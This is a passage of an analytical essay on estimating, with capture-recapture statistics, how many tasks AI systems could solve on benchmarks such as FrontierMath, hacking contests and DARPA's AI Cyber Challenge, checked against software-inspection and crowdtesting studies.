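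Part of the gap comes from the change of models, since some of the 13 extra problems may suit Gemini or another model better than OpenAI's. But this can't explain the whole gap, because ChatGPT Agent's own results also suggest that the estimate is too low. It solved 130 problems in 8 runs and 142 in 16, and Epoch AI extrapolates that further runs could add another 6% of the list, or about 17 problems. Even if these included all ten problems that GPT-5 had solved and ChatGPT Agent had not, about seven would be new to both groups, compared with the one or two estimated from the overlap.

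The likely cause is that the problems differ in difficulty. Models solved more of the problems in the lower tiers, and many of the same problems are probably easy for two models from the same company.

Leaked answers could also increase the agreement. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 237 of its 290 problems. Later results give little sign of a leak. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* covers a separate set of harder problems, where GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 problems that OpenAI does not have and only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI has.

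### Estimates from all six groups

With six groups and 25 singletons, the first-order jackknife gives 165 + 5/6 × 25, or about 186 solvable problems. This estimator treats the groups as interchangeable, although one run of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think produced two singletons while 32 runs of GPT-5 produced one.

Chao's formula also needs the number of doubletons, which Epoch AI does not give. With Q2 doubletons, the estimated total is 165 + 260 / Q2.

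| Doubletons | Chao's estimate of the total |
|---|---|
| 5 | 217 |
| 10 | 191 |
| 17 | 180 |
| 25 | 175 |
| 33 | 173 |

The published counts narrow this range considerably. The four smaller groups together solved 46% of the list, or about 133 problems, which is enough to fill in the table below.

| | GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent | GPT-5 only | ChatGPT Agent only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one smaller group solved it | 107 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
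| No smaller group solved it | 17 | 1 | 14 | 125 |

For example, GPT-5 solved ten problems that ChatGPT Agent did not. Only one of those was a singleton, so a smaller group must have solved the other nine. (Rounding in the 46% means that the 107 and the 17 could each be off by one.)

The 17 problems that only GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent solved are certainly doubletons. The 107 problems in the top left cell have at least three solvers, so none of them are doubletons. The groups of 9 and 4 problems could be doubletons, and so could 3 of the group of 13, since the other 10 are singletons. There are therefore 17 to 33 doubletons, or 16 to 34 allowing for rounding, and Chao's estimate is between 173 and 181.

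This estimate isn't a guaranteed lower bound, because the groups differ in skill and tools. ChatGPT Agent alone contributed 14 of the 25 singletons.

A log-linear model can use the same table if we treat the four smaller groups as one. With the highest-order interaction set to zero, the headroom is

107 × 1 × 14 × 13 / (17 × 9 × 4) = 32

The total would then be 197. But the 1 in this formula is the number of problems that only GPT-5 solved. If it alone had solved two, the estimated headroom would have doubled to 64.

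The estimate depends heavily on which two of the three columns are assumed to be independent. If GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent succeed independently on the problems that the smaller groups missed, the headroom is 1 × 14 / 17, or about one problem. If ChatGPT Agent and the smaller groups succeed independently on the problems that GPT-5 missed, the headroom is 14 × 13 / 4, or about 46. Neither assumption is convincing. The two OpenAI models probably have similar strengths, which makes the first estimate too low, and ChatGPT Agent had a tool that the smaller groups lacked, which makes the second too high.

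Epoch AI instead extrapolated from repeated runs. For both GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, each doubling of the number of runs added about one percentage point less than the previous doubling. If that pattern continued until the gains reached zero, further runs would add about 7 points to the 57% of problems already solved. Epoch AI then assumed that the remaining models had as much left to gain as ChatGPT Agent, which brought the cap to 70%, or 203 problems.

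Epoch AI describes this last stage as guesswork. It assumes that no two models would newly solve the same task, which pushes the estimate up. It also covers only further runs of the same systems, while the jackknife is meant to account for further groups.

### Running GPT-5 again

The 32 runs of GPT-5 come closer to meeting the estimators' assumptions, since every run used the same model and set-up.

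| Runs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at least once | 85 | 101 | 114 | 123 | 130 | 134 |

The gain from each doubling of the number of runs fell from 16 problems to 4, whereas logarithmic growth would have kept it constant. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 would probably level off below 50%, or 145 problems, but could not rule out very slow growth without a limit.

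The jackknife gives a similar figure. Going from 16 runs to 32 added about 4.4 solved problems before rounding, or 0.27 per run. The last run should have added no more than that on average, so GPT-5 solved at most about nine problems in exactly one of the 32 runs. The jackknife estimate is then at most 134 + 31/32 × 9, or about 143. As before, this estimate could be far too low if many problems have a tiny chance of success.

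To look for solvable problems among the 125 that no run of any model had solved, Epoch AI drew ten at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. GPT-5 solved none of them.

Ten problems are too few to set a tight limit, however. If GPT-5 could have solved 31 of the 125 problems with 100 more attempts each, a random sample of ten would still have included none of those 31 about 5% of the time. So the test is compatible with a total of up to about 196 solved problems. A sample of 50 with no solves would have reduced the limit from 31 further problems to 5, but it would have taken 5,000 attempts instead of 1,000.

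The test also gives little information about problems with very low solve probabilities. The ten-step task described earlier, which has a 1-in-1,024 chance of being solved on each attempt, would remain unsolved after all 132 attempts 88% of the time. Epoch AI uses the same example and would still count such a problem as within reach.

### The problems that only ChatGPT Agent solved

ChatGPT Agent was the only system in the pool with a web search tool, and Epoch AI thinks this explains ChatGPT Agent's 14 singletons. No FrontierMath problem can be answered by search alone, but some require finding and adapting an obscure result. The evidence is only suggestive, since ChatGPT Agent also differs from GPT-5 in other ways. Running GPT-5 with and without search would isolate the effect of search, and Epoch AI planned to try adding search to its own scaffold.

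Good-Turing badly underestimates ChatGPT Agent's contribution when applied to the other five groups, which solved 151 problems. Without ChatGPT Agent, their singletons would be the 11 they already had, the 17 problems that only GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent solved, and up to 4 more that ChatGPT Agent shared with a single smaller group. With these 28 to 32 singletons, Good-Turing predicts about six new problems from a sixth group, but ChatGPT Agent added 14.

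Groups without web search cannot solve problems that need it, so these problems did not affect the overlap between those groups. When a group with search is added, the problems it solves by searching count as singletons, meaning that only one group solved them, and they raise the estimate. Here the jackknife estimate rises from 173–177 to 186.

The new estimate still can't be used to tell how many search-dependent problems remain, because only one group could attempt them properly. If all 14 singletons depend on search, they are one team's score on that kind of problem and give only a lower bound on how many can be solved. A second group with search would provide an overlap. If it also solved 14 such problems, the estimated total would be 16 if the two groups had 12 in common, and 49 if they had only 4.

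### Errors in the problems

Epoch AI allowed for errors in up to 10% of the problems and concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time. But by May 2026 an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. On 12 June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all four tiers. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrections and 5 removals in the lower three tiers.

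Broken problems that stay unsolved do not change the estimated total, but they affect how the unsolved problems should be interpreted. The original three tiers contained 300 problems, ten of them public, so at least 118 of the 290 private problems had errors. The pooled runs had left 125 unsolved.

In the extreme case, errors could therefore explain almost all of the unsolved problems. They probably explain fewer, because a model can still give the expected answer to an ambiguous question. But only 30% of the list lay above Epoch AI's 70% cap, and more than 40% had errors, so we can no longer conclude that 20% of the list was beyond the models, even if the cap was right for the uncorrected list.

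### Scores since 2025

Newer models soon passed the cap. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first on the corrected version, with 87% on the lower three tiers and 88% on Tier 4. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI has since claimed that its model of the same name scored 98% on Tier 4.

A score of 87% on the 285 private problems in the corrected lower tiers is about 248 solves, well above the cap of 203. At least 83 of those were not among the 165 that models had solved by October 2025. Epoch AI corrected up to 123 of the private problems, so the corrections alone could account for all 83. Epoch AI also found that all scores were higher on the corrected version, so better models don't explain the whole increase.

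Even if Claude Fable 5 had solved 248 problems on the uncorrected list, that would not refute an estimate for the 2025 models. Such estimates assume a fixed set of solvable problems, which a new model can enlarge. A fair test would be to run the 2025 systems many more times on the uncorrected list and check whether their combined total exceeded 203. Running them on the corrected list would better test their mathematical ability, but it would not test the original estimate.

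Tier 4 shows how quickly a new model can make an estimate obsolete. In October 2025, when Tier 4 had 48 private problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one in its web app and one on Epoch's scaffold. These runs are close to two elicitation teams using the same model. Each run solved six problems and together they solved eight, so they had four in common. Lincoln-Petersen gives 6 × 6 / 4 = 9 solvable problems, the same number that all models together had solved by then.

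The number of Tier 4 problems solved had risen to 13 before GPT-5.2 Pro's run. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those and 4 others. This gives an estimate of 13 × 15 / 11, or about 18 solvable problems. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 38% of Tier 4, or 18 problems, by itself. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of the corrected Tier 4, or about 36 of 41 private problems. The estimates of 9 and 18 may both have been accurate for the models that produced the data.

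### The AI vs. Humans contest

Palisade's two hacking contests in March 2025 had real elicitation teams, although the teams could choose their own models. One of the contests, AI vs. Humans, had 20 challenges and lasted 48 hours. According to Petrov and Volkov, four of the seven agents solved 19, one solved 18 and two solved 14.

Totals alone usually can't reveal the overlap, but here one extra fact is enough. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), an account by the contest's co-organiser, states that the AI teams together missed only one challenge. All the agents that solved 19 must therefore have solved the same 19. (Hack The Box counts eight AI teams, five of them with 19 solves, but this does not affect the argument.)

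At least four agents thus solved every challenge that any agent solved. This leaves no singletons or doubletons, so both the jackknife and the bias-corrected version of Chao's formula give a headroom of zero. Results from only the two agents with 14 solves would have left a wide range of estimates. They had between 9 and 14 solves in common, which gives a Lincoln-Petersen estimate of 14 to 22 solvable challenges in total.

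The true headroom is either zero or one, depending on the last challenge. Nineteen human teams solved all 20 challenges, so the last one was not broken. Hack The Box suggests that it may have required agents to inspect a running program's memory or reconstruct heavily disguised code, but has not confirmed either. If the agents lacked a necessary tool, the challenge was method-bound. But they may just have missed the solution. If each of the seven independently had a one-in-three chance of solving it, all seven would still fail about 6% of the time.

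However, the agents were probably not independent. Palisade and a participant called Imperturbable both used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Anthropic lists the contest among those that Claude entered. A weakness in Claude could have affected several entries.

The result also covers only a narrow range of hacking, because Petrov and Volkov chose cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges that agents could solve without contacting another machine. They aimed for a difficulty at which AI would solve about half the challenges, based on earlier tests of React&Plan, one of Palisade's own agents. In the contest, React&Plan solved 70% and four other agents solved 95%. The other teams did better than Palisade had expected from testing its own agent, but this left almost no unsolved challenges on which to test an estimate of headroom.

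### The Cyber Apocalypse contest

Cyber Apocalypse was much harder for the agents. CAI solved 20 of the 62 challenges, and Palisade's three agents solved 5, 3 and 2. From these totals, we know only that the agents together solved between 20 and 30 different challenges. The table shows the Lincoln-Petersen estimate for CAI and Palisade's best agent, which depends on how many challenges both solved.

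| Challenges solved by both | Estimated solvable total |
|---|---|
| 5 | 20 |
| 4 | 25 |
| 3 | 33 |
| 2 | 50 |
| 1 | 100, more than the list contains |
| 0 | No finite estimate |

Using all four agents does not help unless we know how their solved challenges overlap, because the published totals fit cases that give very different estimates. Suppose CAI solved everything that Palisade's agents solved, so that the four solved 20 challenges between them. If no two Palisade agents solved the same challenge, 10 challenges have exactly one solver and 10 have exactly two, and Chao's formula gives an estimated total of 24 solvable challenges. If instead each weaker Palisade agent solved only challenges that the stronger ones had also solved, 15 challenges have exactly one solver and 2 have exactly two, and the formula gives 62, which is the whole list.

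Results for each challenge would show which case is closer to the truth. An evaluator could also group the challenges by difficulty, because Hack The Box records how long the median participant takes from first opening a challenge to submitting the flag. Petrov and Volkov used these times to estimate that AI agents could solve challenges that take the median participant about an hour.

The overlap would still be informative for only about a third of the challenges. The other 41 or so required external machines, so a low overlap there would mostly reflect the limits of Palisade's scaffold. CAI's score on those 41 is effectively a single team's result, so it gives a lower bound on how many are solvable, but no estimate of how many more a second well-equipped team could solve.

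## Tests in which the true total was known

Researchers can test the estimation method on software by planting defects in a program, or using a document whose defects are already on record, and comparing the estimate with the true total. They can't check estimates of how many FrontierMath problems the models of 2025 could have solved with unlimited further runs, because nobody knows the true number.

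### Software inspections

Software engineers have used capture-recapture in inspections since 1992, according to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. They first applied it to inspections of software designs and intended to use the estimate to judge whether a second inspection was worthwhile.

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues compared the models on data from actual inspections. The number of inspectors strongly affected accuracy. With fewer than four, no model was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. In *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment*, Kläs, Nakao and colleagues (2008) also give four as the minimum and call this requirement the method's main problem.

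The usual advice is to use at least four inspectors and a model that lets defects differ in how hard they are to find. Ahrefors and colleagues report that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, one such model. According to Wang and colleagues, a later systematic review named three estimators as the most studied and most effective in software engineering: the jackknife, Chao's formula, and another formula by Chao that lets inspectors differ in skill instead.

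A short calculation shows why four inspectors might be enough for documents but not for hard AI tasks. Suppose every inspector independently has the same chance p of finding each defect. The first-order jackknife then gives, on average, the following share of the true total:

1 − (1 − p)^m + (m − 1) × p × (1 − p)^(m − 1)

| Chance of finding a defect | 2 inspectors | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
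| 30% | 72% | 95% | 107% | 112% | 112% |
| 20% | 52% | 74% | 90% | 100% | 113% |
| 10% | 28% | 43% | 56% | 67% | 90% |

With two inspectors, the estimate is far too low in every row. With four, it is within about 10% of the truth if each inspector finds 20% or 30% of the defects. If each finds only 10%, reaching the same accuracy takes eight inspectors. When a document contains both easy and hard defects, the overestimate for the easy ones partly cancels the underestimate for the hard ones, which may help explain the jackknife's good record. But the cancellation depends on the mixture, so an evaluator whose unsolved tasks are mostly hard cannot rely on it.

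*A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* reports that even the recommended model, the best in a comprehensive evaluation, produced extreme outliers, which could discourage people from using it. In *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) observe that most research had focused on single estimates and argue that confidence intervals are preferable because they give more information.

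### Correcting for past errors

If the estimates are usually too low, they can be raised by the amount that earlier ones fell short. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam attribute the underestimates to assumptions that software development does not fully meet (*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*). They added a correction based on experience from earlier inspections, which improved the estimates in their experiment. Runeson and Wohlin (1998) tested an experience-based method on inspections of C code and also found a significant improvement (*An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections*).

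*A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) tried to calibrate the models using their relative errors on other inspections. It identified theoretical limitations of this approach, and the data confirmed them.

A correction factor calculated from one task list works on another only if the two lists have a similar mixture of difficulties and the teams are similar. On the original invented list, the two-team estimate was 37 when the true total was 60, so an evaluator might decide to multiply future estimates by 1.62. On the invented list where half the tasks had a solve probability of 0.6 and half 0.3, the true total was also 60, but the estimate was 54, which the correction would raise to 88. A company that inspects similar documents every month with the same staff may be able to use such a correction, but an evaluator with a new model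 and a new task list usually can't.

### Deciding when to close a crowdtest

In crowdtesting, a manager must decide when to stop accepting bug reports from outside testers. In 2018 Wang and colleagues tested capture-recapture as a way to make this decision, using 218 completed tasks from a large Chinese platform. The tasks had received 46,434 reports in total, and averaged 213 reports and 26 different bugs each.

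Wang and colleagues had no separate teams to compare, so they treated each batch of three to eight consecutive reports as one trapping session. The table shows how far five estimators were from the final number of bugs after a given share of the reports had arrived.

| Estimator | Median error at 10% of reports | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | Standard deviation at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs and batches alike | −35% | −10% | −4% | 0% | 29% |
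| Batches differ (Chao) | −40% | −15% | −5% | 0% | 13% |
| Bugs differ (Chao) | −36% | −12% | −2% | 0% | 20% |
| Bugs differ (jackknife) | −33% | −6% | 0% | +8% | 35% |
| Both differ | −29% | −8% | −4% | 0% | 19% |

Wang and colleagues preferred the last estimator for its combination of accuracy and stability. It divides the number of bugs found by the estimated coverage C, then adds a correction for unequal difficulty:

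N = S / C + (Q1 / C) × γ²

Here γ² estimates the squared coefficient of variation of the bugs' chances of being found. In the original five-team example, C is 0.925 and γ² is 0.23, so the formula gives 48. This estimate is further from the true total of 60 than Chao's 52 or the jackknife's 50, so the formula's success in crowdtesting doesn't make it the best choice for elicitation.

The "true" total in this test was the number of bugs that testers had reported by the end, so an estimator that correctly allowed for bugs nobody reported would have scored badly. The jackknife's apparent overestimates may partly reflect such bugs. Using this total also made the test easier than it looks, because late in a task most of the bugs it included were already known, and an estimator had little left to predict.

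Wang and colleagues used the preferred estimator to simulate closing each task once the estimated total number of bugs equalled the number found and had stayed unchanged for two batches. The median task would have missed no bugs and saved 30% of its cost. But the share of bugs found had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, so some tasks would have closed much too early.

A companion paper on the same data, *Crowdtesting* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2018), reached a conclusion less favourable to capture-recapture. It compared the method with simpler rules, including one that closes a task after about 20 consecutive reports without a new bug.

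| Basis for closing the task | Median share of bugs found | Median cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| No new bug in about 20 reports | 91% | 49% |
| Two-sample formula | 93% | 48% |
| Both bugs and batches differ | 92% | 41% |
| Bugs differ (Chao) | 90% | 41% |
| Bugs differ (jackknife) | 96% | 7% |
| Batches differ (Chao) | 50% | 67% |

The two best results are close for a reason that has little to do with estimation. The two-sample rule compares the latest batch, containing n2 bugs, with the n1 bugs found earlier, and closes the task when the estimated total equals the number found. That condition is

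n1 × n2 / overlap = n1 + n2 − overlap

which rearranges to (n1 − overlap) × (n2 − overlap) = 0. In practice, the task closes when every bug in the latest batch is already known. This is nearly the same rule as waiting for a run of reports with nothing new.

The stopping rule also explains why the jackknife saved so little. Its estimate equals the number of bugs found only when there are no singletons, so the task stays open until every bug found has appeared in at least two batches. An evaluator can avoid this problem by comparing the expected yield with a threshold instead of waiting for the estimated headroom to reach zero.

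In one direct check of the two-sample formula's accuracy, the *Crowdtesting* paper used it to close tasks once the bugs found reached 80% of the estimated total. The median task closed with only 65% of its eventual bugs found, so the estimated totals were usually too low.

All the rules in that paper failed on tasks where the discovery of new bugs stalled for a while and then rose sharply again, which happened in 19 of the 218 tasks. Any rule based on recent discoveries tends to close such a task during the stall.

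### Sixty-three planted vulnerabilities

The method can be tested on the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), run by the US defence research agency DARPA, because the organisers knew the total. In the final, seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair vulnerabilities in real open-source software without human help. The organisers had modelled most of these vulnerabilities on past bugs and inserted them into the code. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the results in detail.

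DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) states that the teams found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. The announcement originally gave the total as 70, which DARPA corrected without changing the 54. DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast from September, still gave the total as 70. Zhang and colleagues' separate counts, covered below, also add up to 43 patches, which suggests that they and DARPA describe the same list of vulnerabilities.

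After the competition, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer on the same 63 vulnerabilities. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes the program crash, and a parallel fuzzer does this on many processors at once. It found 34 of the vulnerabilities. The teams had found 54, including 22 that the fuzzer missed, so 54 − 22 = 32 were found by both, and the fuzzer found two that the teams missed.

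The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 54 × 34 / 32, or about 57. The two lists together contained 56 vulnerabilities, so the estimate implies that one or two were missing from both, but there were seven.

Chapman's estimate is also 57, with a standard error of 1.5. The symmetric 95% interval, 54 to 60, excludes the true total. The logarithmic interval, calculated as for Chao's estimate, runs from 56 to 64 and just includes it. A careful evaluator would therefore have considered seven remaining vulnerabilities possible, but only as an extreme case.

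The estimate was too low because the two lists were not independent. The teams found 94% of the vulnerabilities that the fuzzer found, but only 76% of those it missed. The dependence number ξ from the Kosovo example, which equals 1 when the lists are independent, was about 0.2 here. Lowering ξ from 1 to 0.7, as in that example, would have raised the estimated number remaining only from 1.4 to 2.

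The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 vulnerabilities in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, so making a separate estimate for each language can remove a bias. But the result depends heavily on the languages of the two vulnerabilities that only the fuzzer found. The estimated number remaining is 0.6 if both were in C, 4.9 if there was one in each language, and 14 if both were in Java. The true number was seven, with two in C and five in Java.

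The seven teams can also be treated as seven trapping sessions. From Zhang and colleagues' counts of submissions and their accuracy, the systems made about 43, 41, 34, 28, 28, 28 and 1 correct findings, though some of these may have been real bugs instead of planted ones. If all vulnerabilities were equally hard and the systems independent, the total N would satisfy

N × (1 − (1 − 43/N) × (1 − 41/N) × … × (1 − 1/N)) = 54

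The solution is 54.1, which leaves almost nothing to find, but the teams had actually missed nine. Removing five findings from each of the six larger scores, to allow for real bugs, would still leave the estimated headroom below one. Chao's formula requires the numbers of singletons and doubletons, which cannot be worked out from these totals. The first-order jackknife would give the true nine only if there were about 11 singletons.

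### Two agents using the same model

The competition's data contain a closer equivalent of two elicitation teams. For each of the 63 vulnerabilities, Zhang and colleagues gave two agents an input that triggered it and asked them to write a patch. The agents were Claude Code, a general coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a small agent specialised in security. Both ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had three runs per vulnerability. Claude Code produced valid patches for 33 vulnerabilities, MultiRetrieval for 31, and the two together for 36, so both patched 28 of the same vulnerabilities.

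The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 33 × 31 / 28 = 36.5 patchable vulnerabilities, which implies that less than one was missed by both agents. But the competition systems patched 16 of the 27 vulnerabilities that both had missed.

The estimate may still be right for what more agents of the same kind could patch. The competition systems used several models and had budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, whereas the two agents cost $341 for the whole experiment. Some of the 16 patches may have been beyond Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But an evaluator who read 36.5 as the number of vulnerabilities that AI could patch would have been badly wrong, despite the narrow 95% interval of 35 to 38.

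The competition systems failed to patch 9 of the vulnerabilities that the agents had patched. The systems therefore patched 36 − 9 + 16 = 43, which matches DARPA's figure. Treating the two agents as one list and the seven systems as another gives a third comparison.

| Lists compared | Successes on each list | On both | Estimated total | Estimated number left | Actual number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
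| Fuzzer and competition systems, finding | 34 and 54 | 32 | 57 | 1.4 | 7 |
| MultiRetrieval and Claude Code, patching | 31 and 33 | 28 | 37 | 0.5 | 27 |
| Both agents and competition systems, patching | 36 and 43 | 27 | 57 | 5.3 | 11 |

The last column counts all 63 vulnerabilities as patchable, including those that no AI system patched. Every estimate was too low. The estimate from the two agents with the same model was furthest off, and the one from the last pair of lists was closest. One likely reason is that the competition systems often failed for reasons unrelated to difficulty. They sometimes ran out of time or never found the vulnerability they needed to patch, while the agents received an input that triggered it.

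The estimate also depends heavily on checking successes by hand. Automatic tests accepted patches from Claude Code for 53 vulnerabilities and from MultiRetrieval for 57, but two reviewers then rejected 20 and 26 of these, respectively. Many of the rejected patches suppressed the crash without repairing its cause, or changed what the program did. Without this review, the overlap would have been between 47 and 53 and the estimated total between 57 and 64. The evaluator would have concluded that the model behind both agents could patch nearly every vulnerability on the list.

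### Crashes and shared fuzzers

Several competition systems stopped working partway through. Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third of seven phases, and Theori's showed none after the fourth. The organisers released eight of the planted vulnerabilities after that. The winning system, Team Atlanta's, was unavailable for all the challenges based on Apache POI, a Java library with seven planted vulnerabilities.

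If an evaluator records these gaps as zeros, the effect on the estimate depends on whether the systems' gaps coincide. Suppose two systems each have a 60% chance of finding each of 60 equally hard vulnerabilities. If both crash halfway through the list, each finds 18 on average and they share 10.8, so the estimate is 30, half the true total. If only one crashes, they find 18 and 36 on average and share 10.8, so the estimate is the correct 60. If one runs only during the first half and the other only during the second, the overlap is zero and there is no finite estimate.

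Smaller faults also produced misleading zeros. One vulnerability in systemd, a Linux system manager, caused a crash only on the second execution, so systems that ran each input only once discarded valid findings. In the network tool Shadowsocks, five planted bugs in one function differed only by line number, and some systems mistook them for duplicates. A bug in the video decoder dav1d required a particular error detector, which only Trail of Bits' system handled successfully. That bug was a singleton because of a configuration setting, so its singleton status is weak evidence of how hard it was to find.

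Shared methods distort the overlap in the opposite direction. All seven systems ran parallel fuzzers, so the separate fuzzer in Zhang and colleagues' test was essentially a component they already contained. If the systems had run perfectly, they would probably have found all 34 vulnerabilities that this fuzzer found, making the overlap 34 and the estimated number remaining zero.

Zhang and colleagues say the systems missed fuzzer-findable vulnerabilities mainly because of infrastructure faults. The estimate that one or two vulnerabilities remained therefore resulted from those faults. The faults moved the estimate slightly closer to the true number, seven, but for reasons unrelated to those seven vulnerabilities.

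Some of those seven were probably method-bound, so more teams with the same methods would probably have missed them too. Two in the file-transfer program curl required working through encryption or similar transformations, where the language models kept making mistakes. Zhang and colleagues think solving them will require tools to check each step. In the PDF library PDFBox, one bug caused repeated timeouts that kept the systems from reaching others behind it, and no system tried repairing that bug so it could continue the search.

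### How well defects stand in for AI tasks

The total of 63 includes every planted vulnerability, even any that no team of this kind could find. The estimator was not designed to count those, so the gap between 57 and 63 reflects both their inclusion and the estimator's own error.

The number of planted vulnerabilities may also be easier to estimate than the number of solvable tasks in a demanding benchmark. The organisers wanted to test patching as well as discovery, so they made many of the vulnerabilities in some projects easy for a fuzzer to find. A benchmark meant to challenge the best models is likely to contain more tasks with very low solve probabilities. Overlap gives the least information about such tasks, so the error could be larger than in the competition.

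In other respects, a fixed task list is simpler than a set of real bugs. Even the number of real bugs found can be uncertain. DARPA counted 18 real vulnerabilities among the teams' findings in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. The first PDFBox bug also prevented teams from reaching another bug, whereas solving one task on a list does not usually prevent a team from reaching another.

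The software results are therefore better evidence about the direction of the error than about its size. Underestimates recur in inspections with few inspectors, in early crowdtesting estimates and in all three comparisons from the AI Cyber Challenge, but none of these studies provides a multiplier that an evaluator could apply to a solve matrix. The most similar case, the two agents with the same model, had only two columns, and it is unclear how many of the other 27 patches that model could have written with better elicitation.
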